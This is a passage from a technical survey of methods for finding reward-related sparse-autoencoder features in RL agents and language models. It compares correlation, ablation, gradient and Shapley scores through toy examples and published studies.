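The simplest target is the immediate reward $r_t$. Suppose every CoinRun episode lasts 100 steps and ends when the agent touches the coin, so one step in 100 brings a reward. A feature that is active only on that step has a correlation of 1 with reward, but one that is active for the last 20 steps, while the coin is in view, has a correlation of 0.20. A feature that is equally active on every step never varies, so it has no correlation with reward, and a feature for the agent's destination might well behave like that. Sparse reward also makes the correlation sensitive to timing. If the feature that had a correlation of 1 is instead active one step before the recorded reward, its correlation drops to −0.01.

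Using the return $G_t$ as the target reduces the problem of delay, because earlier steps get credit for the later reward. But within a successful episode, the return rises steadily as the coin gets closer, so any feature that also rises steadily has a correlation near 1, even if it only tracks the time since the start, while the coin-in-view feature has a correlation of 0.69. Failures change the ranking again, because the return is 0 throughout a failed episode, whereas with $\gamma = 0.999$ it varies by less than 1 point within a successful one. If 1 episode in 200 fails, the failures contribute about six times as much variance as the timing, and the ranking mostly reflects whatever distinguishes those few episodes.

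Neuroscientists have had the same problem with time. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that even weak temporal correlations in recordings can make neurons appear to represent the value of an action when they don't. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* explains that neural activity and action values both tend to drift slowly, and describes a check that compares a neuron's activity with behavior from other sessions. For an agent, the researcher can compare each feature's activations with the returns at the same time steps in other episodes. A feature that correlates just as strongly with those returns is probably tracking time.

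The TD error largely removes this trend because it measures only what the critic did not predict, but it also removes rewards that the critic predicts well. If the value estimate is 9.9 just before the agent touches the coin, the TD error is only 0.1, and a coin feature may rank below one that responds to unpredicted events.

A fourth target is whether the whole episode succeeds. This gives only one label per episode, so the researcher has to reduce each feature's activations to one number per episode, usually their average or maximum. Episode length can then affect the score, since a longer episode gives a feature more chances to reach a high maximum.

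### Detecting reward without pursuing it

All four targets depend on the reward, which the environment determines. A CoinRun agent that only runs right still touches the coin whenever the coin is in its path. A feature that detects contact with the coin will then correlate perfectly with reward, just as it would in an agent that seeks coins. On the training levels, a feature for the end wall would also score well, since the coin is always next to it. The calculation doesn't involve the layers after the SAE, so a feature can top the ranking even if nothing in the network uses it.

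In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias with a language model. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Some features separated the two groups, but so did simple properties of the text. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of high-reward responses and 69% of low-reward ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for high-reward responses and 453 for low-reward ones.

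A classifier that used only a response's length and whether it had a boxed answer and a closed reasoning section scored a random high-reward response above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time, though this varied a lot between test splits. A classifier based on words and phrases did so 75% of the time on held-out responses. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a response is complete and is weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning.

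Their results also show how selection can exaggerate a finding. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for distinct ones. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected them into a simpler space. They chose those features using the same responses they used to compute the score. When they repeated the procedure with a general-purpose SAE, no feature passed the selection threshold.

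### The agent's own play, and chance

Correlation also depends on which states the agent visits. Suppose an agent meets a buzzsaw in half of all episodes and fails in 1 of 200, always by hitting one. The correlation between meeting a buzzsaw and succeeding is only −0.07, because the agent nearly always gets past them. A buzzsaw feature would therefore rank low, although Hilton and colleagues' agent hit far more buzzsaws without such a feature. If an agent never failed, success would not vary and no feature would correlate with it. Recording a weaker agent from earlier in training gives more varied outcomes, but that agent may have different features and even a different goal.

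Some features will also rank high by chance when you test thousands of them. With 10,000 features unrelated to success, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.4 over 100 episodes and about 0.04 over 10,000 episodes. Recording more steps per episode helps much less than recording more episodes, because neighboring steps are similar. It's safer to choose the features on one set of episodes and measure their correlations on another.

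### A TD-error feature in Llama 3

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, which learned simple games from its prompt without further training. In the first game, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again to receive points. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes each and often found the best choices.

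Llama has no value head, so they fitted a separate Q-learning model to its choices. This model keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state, and updates it using the TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

They then correlated this error with the SAE features from each of Llama's 80 blocks. The highest correlation was 0.58, for a feature in block 34, so the two signals share about a third of their variance. Setting this feature to zero before each choice significantly lowered Llama's returns and made its choices less like those of the Q-learning model. Zeroing the least correlated feature in the same block did not make the choices less like the Q-learning model's.

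This is good evidence that the feature matters, but the control is not ideal. Demircan and colleagues chose the control feature for its low correlation, not for similar activity, so part of the difference may come from how much each edit changed the activations. The 0.58 is also somewhat optimistic, because they chose to average the TD error over the last four transitions partly because this gave a good fit to Llama's activations.

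In a repeat of the test, Llama had to predict the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 by 5 grid. Setting four features to zero, one in each of four blocks and all with correlations of at least 0.75, made its predictions much worse. Doing the same to low-correlation control features had very little effect. Llama also predicted the same moves less well when the prompt contained random rewards, so it was using the rewards and not just copying a sequence.

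Similar correlations appeared in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither model played the first game as well as Llama. Evidently, a model can have a feature that tracks TD error without being able to use it to choose well.

A TD error need not involve reward, either. In a third task, Llama read a random walk through a network of words and predicted the next word. The TD error here was the error in learning which words tend to follow which, and the best features had an average correlation of 0.60 with it. Setting one of these features to zero lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible expected accuracy was 25%. So a TD-error feature may show how a model learns without showing what it pursues.

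Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every block and every task. For the first game, they included variations in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway, because such changes produce large TD errors. An SAE trained on such a narrow set of activations may be more likely to learn a separate feature for TD error than one trained on ordinary text. They acknowledge that their SAEs are unsuitable for finding reward-related features in other tasks.

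### Neurons that predict a correct answer

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) trains a probe to predict reward and checks which neurons it uses, rather than correlating neurons with reward one at a time. The probe is a small network that reads the activations of one layer of a language model and predicts whether the finished answer will be correct. The paper ranks the layer's neurons, meaning single coordinates of the activation vector, by the total size of the probe's weights on each one. Less than 1% of the neurons, which the paper calls value neurons, were enough to predict success about as well as the whole layer.

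They then took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning and set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the edited model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems. The unedited model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
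| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy by 54.9 percentage points on average, and none of the four controls came close to that. The controls included a next-token probe, which had the same design but learned to predict the next word, and Wanda, a pruning method that considers both weights and activations. Zeroing the neurons selected with Wanda did lower accuracy by 27 points in layer 3.

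To test whether the damage was specific to reward, Xu and colleagues zeroed the layer 2 value neurons on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 40.2 points on grade-school math and 16.0 on science questions, but changed little on two tests of factual recall (+3.6 and −3.0). These results fit their interpretation, but general damage could explain them more simply, because reasoning takes more steps than recall and so gives errors more chances to build up.

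Xu and colleagues acknowledge two confounds. Training a probe on different responses may change which neurons are chosen, and the chosen neurons may overlap with coordinates that have very large activations. Zeroing such a coordinate changes the activation vector a lot, whatever the coordinate represents. In layer 2, they also zeroed four other sets, chosen for unusually large activations or similar properties. The most damaging set lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation, but they leave the question open. Nell Watson has also run an independent, pre-registered replication, which Xu and colleagues say improved their understanding of the results.

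Even if the neurons carry reward information, they may have little to do with a goal learned from reward. About 44% of the top 1% of neurons in the trained model were already in the top 1% before any reinforcement learning, compared with about 1% expected by chance. How easy a problem looks also helps predict success. Across four models and two benchmarks, rankings based on the value neurons placed a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for rankings based on question length alone.

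Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict TD errors between paragraphs of an answer. They trained and tested it only on paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3. The average correlation between predicted and estimated TD errors was 0.28 at this threshold and 0.15 at a threshold of 0.1, so a TD-error correlation can depend heavily on which steps the researcher keeps.

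### Selecting by correlation, testing by steering

Recorded activations cannot in general determine what an intervention will do, so a sensible use of correlation is to choose features for a later test. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, built a method for improving language models on this principle. They take the maximum activation of each SAE feature over the tokens of an answer and correlate it with whether the answer is correct. From each layer, they choose the feature with the highest positive correlation. They then steer the model by adding these features to its activations during generation:

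$$h' = h + c_i w_i$$

The strength $c_i$ is the feature's average activation on correct answers. A stricter version tests the features by steering and keeps only those that improve results on validation examples. The program computes the correlations from running totals, so it doesn't have to store the activations. The whole process took about nine minutes for 4,000 examples on one graphics card.

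The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Test | Unsteered | Top feature per layer | Only validated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2% | 55.5% ± 0.6 | 54.7% ± 1.2 |
| BBQ (bias questions without enough information) | 59.5% | 62.1% ± 0.8 | 66.0% ± 2.2 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6% | 73.8% ± 8.8 | 66.1% ± 20.2 |
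| GSM8K (math word problems) | 54.4% | 40.3% ± 24.4 | 53.1% ± 0.7 |

Steering helped on the first three tests, but the HarmBench results varied widely, probably because there were only 108 examples. Steering made the model worse on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues attribute this to adding the same features at every step, when different steps of a calculation need different ones.

The validation stage gives an idea of how often the features most correlated with reward are useful. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of 31 features passed for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 passed for MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Passing shows that adding the feature helps, but not that the model normally relies on it.

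Many of the top features also concerned the form of the answer. In 11 of 25 layers, the feature chosen for MMLU responded to things like punctuation or code syntax. Removing these features left 89% of the improvement intact, so they contributed little despite their high correlations. On the BBQ questions in the table, removing them raised accuracy from 62.1% to 63.9%. Nagilla and colleagues found the same bias toward the form of a successful answer.

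Negative correlations were even less reliable. A feature can be active during failures without causing them, and on BBQ questions with enough information to answer, subtracting the features most strongly linked to wrong answers in every layer lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 12.2%.

Cho and colleagues also tried random features and features chosen with shuffled labels. In both cases, accuracy on MMLU fell to about 6%, from 52% without steering. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though they describe it as close to chance. The edits had probably stopped the model from giving valid answers. These controls show that adding arbitrary features does harm, but they are weak evidence that correlation finds the right ones. Selecting features by mutual information did nearly as well as selecting them by correlation, at 55.0%.

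### Success and failure in a robot policy

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* ranks SAE features of the robot policy OpenVLA by episode success. The policy attempted each of ten household tasks 50 times and succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 attempts. For each feature, the study averaged activations over 40-step windows and took the highest average in each attempt. It then calculated the success rate in the 30 attempts where this peak average was highest.

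For some features, nearly all the highest-scoring attempts had the same outcome. Of the top 30 attempts for feature 480, 29 failed, and of the top 30 for feature 1578, 28 succeeded. Results this extreme would almost never occur by chance, even among 2,048 features, if the attempts were independent and equally difficult, but some tasks were harder than others. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that merely recognized that task would also appear to predict failure. This is less of a concern for feature 480 because its failures came from four tasks. For the other features, comparing attempts within each task would be a better test.

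Timing causes a second problem. Successful attempts end early, while failed ones continue until a limit of 520 steps, so almost all data from late in an episode comes from failures. Feature 480 rises sharply and then stays high while the robot barely moves beside an object, so it may detect that the robot is already stuck. To look for earlier causes, the study examines the interval in which each feature rises.

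It also restarted the simulator from saved states to estimate each failure's point of no return, after which the policy almost never recovered. A classifier using SAE features from before that point gave a randomly chosen failure a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success 71% of the time. So some of the information appears while the policy can still succeed, but this result is for all the features together, not for feature 480 alone.

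The study did not switch off any of these features to see whether the outcome changed. The features come from layer 0, OpenVLA's first layer, and the study averaged them over the parts of the camera image, so they may largely describe what the robot sees. The reconstruction problem that Jin and colleagues found in OpenVLA also affects this layer, where the policy never succeeded when it ran on reconstructions from their own, larger SAE. If the study's smaller SAE has similar gaps, the ranking may leave out the features that matter most for success.

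## How would the scores rank the same three features?

An invented example makes it possible to compute every score for the same features. Suppose an agent in a game like CoinRun has a dictionary of three features, each with an activation of 0 or 1. Feature $c$ is active when a coin is in view, $w$ when the end wall is in view, and $r$ when the path to the right is open. The value estimate and the difference between the two action logits are:

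$$V = 1 + 5w + c, \qquad \ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{left}} = -1 + 4r$$

The value estimate depends mostly on the wall and slightly on the coin, while the actor depends on neither. The actor goes right with 95% probability when the path is open and 27% when it is not open. The weights were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so value estimates and rewards are on different scales.

The researcher records ten training frames. In four of them all three features are active, and three of these four bring a reward of 1. In another four only the path feature is active, in the last two no feature is active, and none of these six brings a reward. The coin and the wall always appear together, as they did in CoinRun's training levels.

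### Three targets

Zero-ablating the wall feature lowers the value estimate by 5 on four of the ten frames and doesn't change it on the other six, so the mean effect is 2.0 in size. The mean effect is 0.4 for the coin feature and 0 for the path feature. When the target is the logit difference, ablating the path feature lowers it by 4 on eight frames, for a mean effect of 3.2 in size, and ablating either of the other two has no effect. The wall ranks first by value and the path first by action. The two lists can't be merged by comparing these sizes, because the value effects are in units of return and the action effects are in logits.

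Correlation with reward gives a third order. The coin feature is active on 40% of frames, reward arrives on 30%, and both happen on 30%, so:

$$\rho_c = \frac{0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.21}} \approx 0.80$$

The wall's correlation is also 0.80, because its activations are identical to the coin's. Recording more training frames or switching to Spearman correlation can't break this tie. The path comes last at 0.33, although it is the only feature that affects what the agent does.

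Gradients give the same scores as zero-ablation here. Both outputs are linear, so their slopes are constant and a straight-line prediction is exact. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people already inspect each coefficient times its feature's value in linear models, and that the gradient serves as the coefficient in a deep network.

The signed effects of mean-ablation add up to zero, as they do for any linear output. For the wall feature, whose average activation is 0.4, mean-ablation lowers the value estimate by 3 on four frames and raises it by 2 on six. Averaging the absolute effects instead gives value-estimate scores of 2.4 for the wall and 0.48 for the coin, and a logit-difference score of 1.28 for the path. The path scores much lower than under zero-ablation because it is active on most frames.

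### Features the network uses and features that predict its output

The observational version of the Shapley value, like correlation, can give credit to a feature the network ignores. A feature's Shapley value is how much the expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features' values could become known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features. For a linear model, it equals the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the mean-ablation effect with the sign reversed. The observational version keeps the correlations, so an ignored feature can get credit for the information it gives about features the network uses.

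On a frame with all three features active, the value estimate is 7, which is 3.6 above its average. The interventional version assigns 3.0 of this to the wall, 0.6 to the coin and nothing to the path. The observational version assigns 1.7 each to the wall and the coin and 0.2 to the path. The path gets some credit because a coin and a wall are more likely when the path is open, even though $r$ does not appear in the formula for $V$.

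Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model that predicted deaths within five years from health survey data. The model did not use body mass index, but the observational version still gave it importance because it correlates with features the model did use. In a test on a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by the interventional version. They recommend the interventional version for explaining a model, and the observational version for studying the process that produced the data. In a simulation with 40 genes that affected a drug response and 960 that did not, the observational version identified more of the 40 than the interventional version did.

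The recorded frames don't even determine how much the coin matters to the value estimate, because of the collinearity that Hilton and colleagues described. For any number $k$, the function

$$V_k = 1 + (5-k)\,w + (1+k)\,c$$

gives the same estimates as $V$ on all ten frames. If $k = 4$, the coin has a weight of 5 and ranks first. If $k = -1$, it has no effect at all. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad class of functions. When an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction outside their recorded variation, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Removing the coin while keeping the wall is such an edit.

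A line fitted to the recordings can therefore badly misestimate a feature's effect. Fitting the value estimate to the coin feature alone gives a slope of 6, but ablating the coin lowers the estimate by only 1. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to the first coordinate predicts that changing it by 1 will change the output by 1, but the actual effect is 0. Ablation and gradients avoid this error because they use the network's own computation.

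### When either object is enough

Now suppose the critic needs only one of the two objects to give a high estimate:

$$V = 1 + 6\min(1,\; c+w)$$

This function also agrees with the first one on all ten frames. On a frame with both objects, ablating either one leaves the estimate unchanged and both gradients are zero, as with the earlier capped sum. Ablating the two together lowers the estimate from 7 to 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline split this drop of 6 equally, giving each feature 3.

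In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje use a network with the same kind of ceiling to motivate another remedy, DeepLIFT. It compares each activation with a reference activation and passes the differences back through the network. With a reference of zero, $c + w$ rises by 2 but the capped sum rises by only 1, so each feature gets half the credit it would get without the cap. The scores are again 3 and 3, after one backward pass instead of several. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT, unlike integrated gradients, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Among methods that follow a single path, only the straight path always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal activations and baselines.

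But SAE features often have very different typical activations. If the wall feature had an activation of 3 and the coin feature still had 1, integrated gradients would give 4.5 to the wall and 1.5 to the coin, although either alone would still be enough. Shapley values computed by switching features on from zero would stay at 3 each, but computing them exactly for thousands of features is impractical because there are too many possible orders.

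Mean-ablation detects both objects in this example, but only because of the frames where neither is present. On those six frames, it raises one feature's activation from 0 to 0.4 and the estimate from 1 to 3.4. On the frames with both objects, the estimate doesn't change. The average effect is 1.44 for each object, and the signed effects don't cancel as they do in the linear case. But the features never have an activation of 0.4 in normal play, so this result would need checking in a real network.

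*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* compares this kind of redundancy to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Neither throw is necessary, yet it would be strange to conclude that neither broke the bottle. The paper recommends building toy models with this property to test search methods. It also cautions that, as of 2024, nobody had shown such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that the effects of overlapping causes often add up.

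Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for redundancy among the connections of GPT-2-small. They classified a connection as redundant if restoring it in a corrupted run had an effect but removing it from a normal run did not. On the task of naming a gift's recipient, these connections almost always came from components that earlier work had assigned the same function. Removing one had little effect on the output, which partly follows from how they chose the connections, but the shared function is independent evidence that the redundancy is real.

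They also explain why a search that discards components one by one finds only part of such a group. In the invented example, the search might ablate the coin first, cause no change in the estimate and discard the coin. Ablating the wall would then lower the estimate by 6, so the search would keep the wall. If it started with the wall, it would discard the wall and keep the coin.

If the critic instead needs both objects, so that $V = 1 + 6cw$, the ten estimates are still the same, but ablating either object or both now lowers the estimate by 6. Integrated gradients still give each object a score of 3, so they don't distinguish this critic from one for which either object is enough.

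Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated groups of SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect was 0.74 times the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 times for groups of three from the same biological pathway. This pattern, which Kendiukhov calls redundancy, is closer to the critic that needs both objects, where the ratio is 6 to 12, or 0.5. The critic that needs only one object has a joint effect of 6 and individual effects of 0, so its joint effect exceeds the sum. Single ablations would easily find features like Geneformer's and overstate their combined effect. Joint effects exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, so redundancy that hides features from single ablations was very rare among the groups tested.

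### Four changed frames

Finally, suppose the researcher records four equally common frames that cover every combination of coin and wall. The path is open in all four, and reward arrives whenever there is a coin. The coin's correlation with reward is now 1 and the wall's is 0. The path feature never varies, so its correlation is undefined.

The table gives the size of the mean effect of ablation, except that the two rows for frames with both objects give the score on one such frame. The "either-object value" is the critic that requires only one of the two objects.

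| Frames | Score and target | Coin | Wall | Path | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training frames | Zero-ablation or gradient, first value | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | Wall |
| Ten training frames | Zero-ablation or gradient, logit difference | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | Path |
| Ten training frames | Correlation with reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | Coin and wall |
| Training frame with both | Zero-ablation or gradient, either-object value | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
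| Training frame with both | Integrated gradients, either-object value | 3 | 3 | 0 | Coin and wall |
| Four changed frames | Zero-ablation, first value | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Wall |
| Four changed frames | Zero-ablation, logit difference | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | Path |
| Four changed frames | Correlation with reward | 1 | 0 | Undefined | Coin |
| Four changed frames | Zero-ablation, either-object value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Coin and wall |

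The agent is the same for both sets of frames, but the coin went from a tie to a perfect correlation with reward. The first critic still gives the wall five times the coin's weight. It estimates 6 on the frame with only a wall, which brings no reward, and 2 on the frame with only a coin, which brings one. The actor's logit difference is 3 on all four frames, so it is equally likely to go right whether or not there is a coin. The correlation of 1 reflects only how this game gives rewards.

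The changed frames alter the sizes of the ablation scores for the two linear outputs, but not their order. For the critic that needs only one object, they give both features nonzero scores under single ablations, because in the frame without a wall, removing the coin lowers the estimate from 7 to 1.

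## Which rankings best predict what an intervention will do?

In the invented example, ranking by correlation with reward put the coin first on the changed frames, although the actor ignored the coin. Trained networks contain similar features. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One language consists of arithmetic expressions that begin with the operator, so the network must track how many expressions are still missing. An SAE for this network had a feature that was active exactly when one expression was missing.

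Menon and colleagues then held the feature at zero, or at its largest magnitude with either sign, while the network finished a sequence. If the network used the feature to count, this should have made it stop too early or too late. Their four examples were missing 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions, and the network wrote exactly that many under every setting. In a simplified version of English, holding an adjective feature at various values also had essentially no visible effect.

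Menon and colleagues trained another SAE on the English network, with an extra loss term that encourages features to have predictable effects on the output. Changing this SAE's adjective feature did alter the mix of parts of speech, which suggests that the network didn't ignore them, although large shifts made the text ungrammatical. The original adjective feature probably tracked the same information but wasn't what later layers used.

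### What recordings leave open

Guo and colleagues explain why recordings of activations and outputs can't settle such questions in general. The ten training frames didn't determine the coin's effect on the value estimate because the coin and the wall never appeared separately. The same problem arises whenever an edit moves the activations in a direction the recordings don't cover.

To prove this, let $V$ contain every direction in which the recorded activation vectors differ from one another, let $x_1$ be one of those vectors, and let $\zeta$ be any vector perpendicular to $V$. If the network computes the target $m(h)$, consider another function:

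$$m_\zeta(h) = m(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every recording, so correlations, differences between group means and trained probes are identical for the two functions. But if an edit moves the activations by $\bar u$ on average, its average effects on the two functions differ by $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. If $\bar u$ has a component outside $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to make the average effect any size, positive or negative.

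With $n$ recordings, $V$ has at most $n-1$ dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, while the activation vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In the median case, the part of a steering edit outside $V$ was over 99.9% as long as the whole edit.

That figure mostly reflects the small groups. For a game-playing agent with 256 coordinates and 100,000 varied frames, the frames may vary at least slightly in every direction, and then this argument wouldn't apply. Directions in which the frames hardly vary would still be a practical problem, and a fitted line can also be wrong for other reasons.

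### Why a fitted line and a gradient disagree

Guo and colleagues use a simple probe, a straight line fitted to the output against the activation vector's component along a feature's direction. Multiplying the line's slope by the average change in that component gives the probe's prediction for an edit, $\rho$. The gradient's prediction is $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[u \cdot g]$, the average over recordings of the edit $u$ times the gradient $g$. They prove that the gap always splits into three parts:

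$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v \cdot \bar g)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)\cdot \bar g}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(u - \bar u)\cdot(g - \bar g)]}_{\text{edit and gradient vary together}}$$

Bars mark averages, and $v$ is the usual change in the whole activation vector when the component changes by the same amount as in the edit. The result follows because $\alpha$ equals $\bar u \cdot \bar g$ plus the last expectation, and the two $v \cdot \bar g$ terms cancel.

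Each part has a toy example in which that part accounts for the entire gap. The last column gives the exact average effect, computed by running the edit through the formula.

| Cause of the gap | Recorded activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | $h^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variables | Two equal coordinates | $h_2$ | Add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
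| Edit and gradient vary together | 0 or 2 | $h^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the curvature example, the line between the two recorded points is flatter than the curve at either point. The omitted-variables example is the one from the previous section with two equal coordinates. In the last example, the edit is largest where the output is most sensitive, so multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity misses part of the zero-ablation effect. The missed part can dominate for rarely active features.

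In the last row, the probe happens to predict the exact effect, while the gradient overstates it by a factor of two. The theorem explains why a probe and a gradient disagree, but only an actual ablation can show which is more accurate.

### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran such ablations on four language models, with one SAE at one layer of each. Their 11 tasks included recalling capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to evaluate them. They picked candidates with FDFI, an importance test that accounts for correlations between features but uses only activations and outputs. They measured the exact effect of each ablation as the change in the log-probability of the answer.

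The table's second column gives the median size of the gradient's prediction, as a percentage of the probe's coefficient, for a one-unit steering edit at the end of the prompt. The other columns compare both kinds of prediction with exact ablations of single features.

| Model | Gradient as share of probe | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with exact effect, gradient | Correlation with exact effect, probe |
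|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Noise in the fitted lines can't explain the difference in size between the probe's and the gradient's predictions. If the two had been equal, noise alone would have produced median shares of 7% to 23%. The probe's predictions were the inaccurate ones. For each task, Guo and colleagues steered the model slightly along each of up to ten features with the largest probe coefficients. The gradient's prediction was closer to the measured response in all 380 cases, and the probe's median overestimate ranged from about 130-fold to 400-fold across the models.

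The sign comparison is partly unfair to the probe because a prediction of exactly zero counted as a wrong sign, which is how the probe could do worse than chance. The probe uses only the last position of the prompt, and about a third of the candidate features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models either were never active there or had almost no effect according to the probe. When the researchers averaged activations over all positions, that share fell to at most 2%. The probe's predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

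The correlations in the table are a useful check on how well the gradient predicts effects. In the Gemma models, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of an effect correctly, but it was much less reliable about the size, which a ranking depends on.

### Large edits

Gradient predictions get worse as edits grow, and Guo and colleagues measured how this affects the choice of a feature. For each of the 28 combinations of model and task that had at least two candidate features, they checked whether a score ranked the feature with the strongest steering response first. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28 on average.

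| Size of the steering edit | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Twice the maximum | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Five times the maximum | 2 | 3 | 5 |

For edits of five times the maximum activation, the gradient was hardly better than chance, and its prediction was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the candidates. A gradient ranking is most accurate for small edits, but these seldom change what a model writes. An edit equal to the maximum activation changed the first token of the answer in 5% to 22% of cases, compared with 30% to 68% at five times the maximum.

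The best score can also depend on the strength of the edit. In their image model, Gu and colleagues found that features chosen by sensitivity alone gave slightly larger responses to weak steering than features chosen by sensitivity times activation, but their responses leveled off sooner as steering strength increased.

### Where attribution did not win

Guo and colleagues also compared rules for choosing sets of features. They divided the evaluation prompts into five parts, ranked features on four, and ablated up to ten features together on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the fifth once. For FDFI, they kept the ranking from the larger selection set. The table shows how much larger the effect of the attribution set was, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, averaged over 28 combinations of model and task.

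| Rival rule | Attribution's average advantage | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between group means | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

Attribution did not reliably beat FDFI. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger effect by 0.21. The 95% interval for attribution's average advantage is −0.18 to 1.44 after allowing for the choice of tasks, and much of that average comes from Gemma-2-9B, where the advantage was 1.38. The result against differences between group means is also fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons. A score computed only from recordings can evidently pick features that matter, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

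The design gave attribution a further advantage. Attribution's selection rule maximized the total predicted effect, so its features all pushed the answer in the same direction. The correlation rule ignored signs, so its features could cancel each other out when ablated together. The probe's sets probably failed because their features were seldom active on the held-out prompts. Guo and colleagues planned the single-ablation tests in advance but designed this comparison of sets after seeing their overall results.

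*Decodability is Not Causality* gives clearer evidence against ranking by gradients. The study told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false, and ablated sets of 16 features. Ablating the features with the largest average gradients changed the answer for only 5.4% of statements, similar to the 6.1% for features whose directions best matched a truth probe. Ablating features near the top of both lists changed 12.1%. Ablating the features that contributed most to the probe's output changed 17.6%, and that ranking used the features' activations but not the model's gradients.

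The gradient score that did worse used sensitivity alone, not sensitivity times activation, so its ranking could include features that were never active. The comparison is therefore not evidence against attribution, but it does show that activations can matter more than gradients for a ranking.

### Comparing good and bad completions

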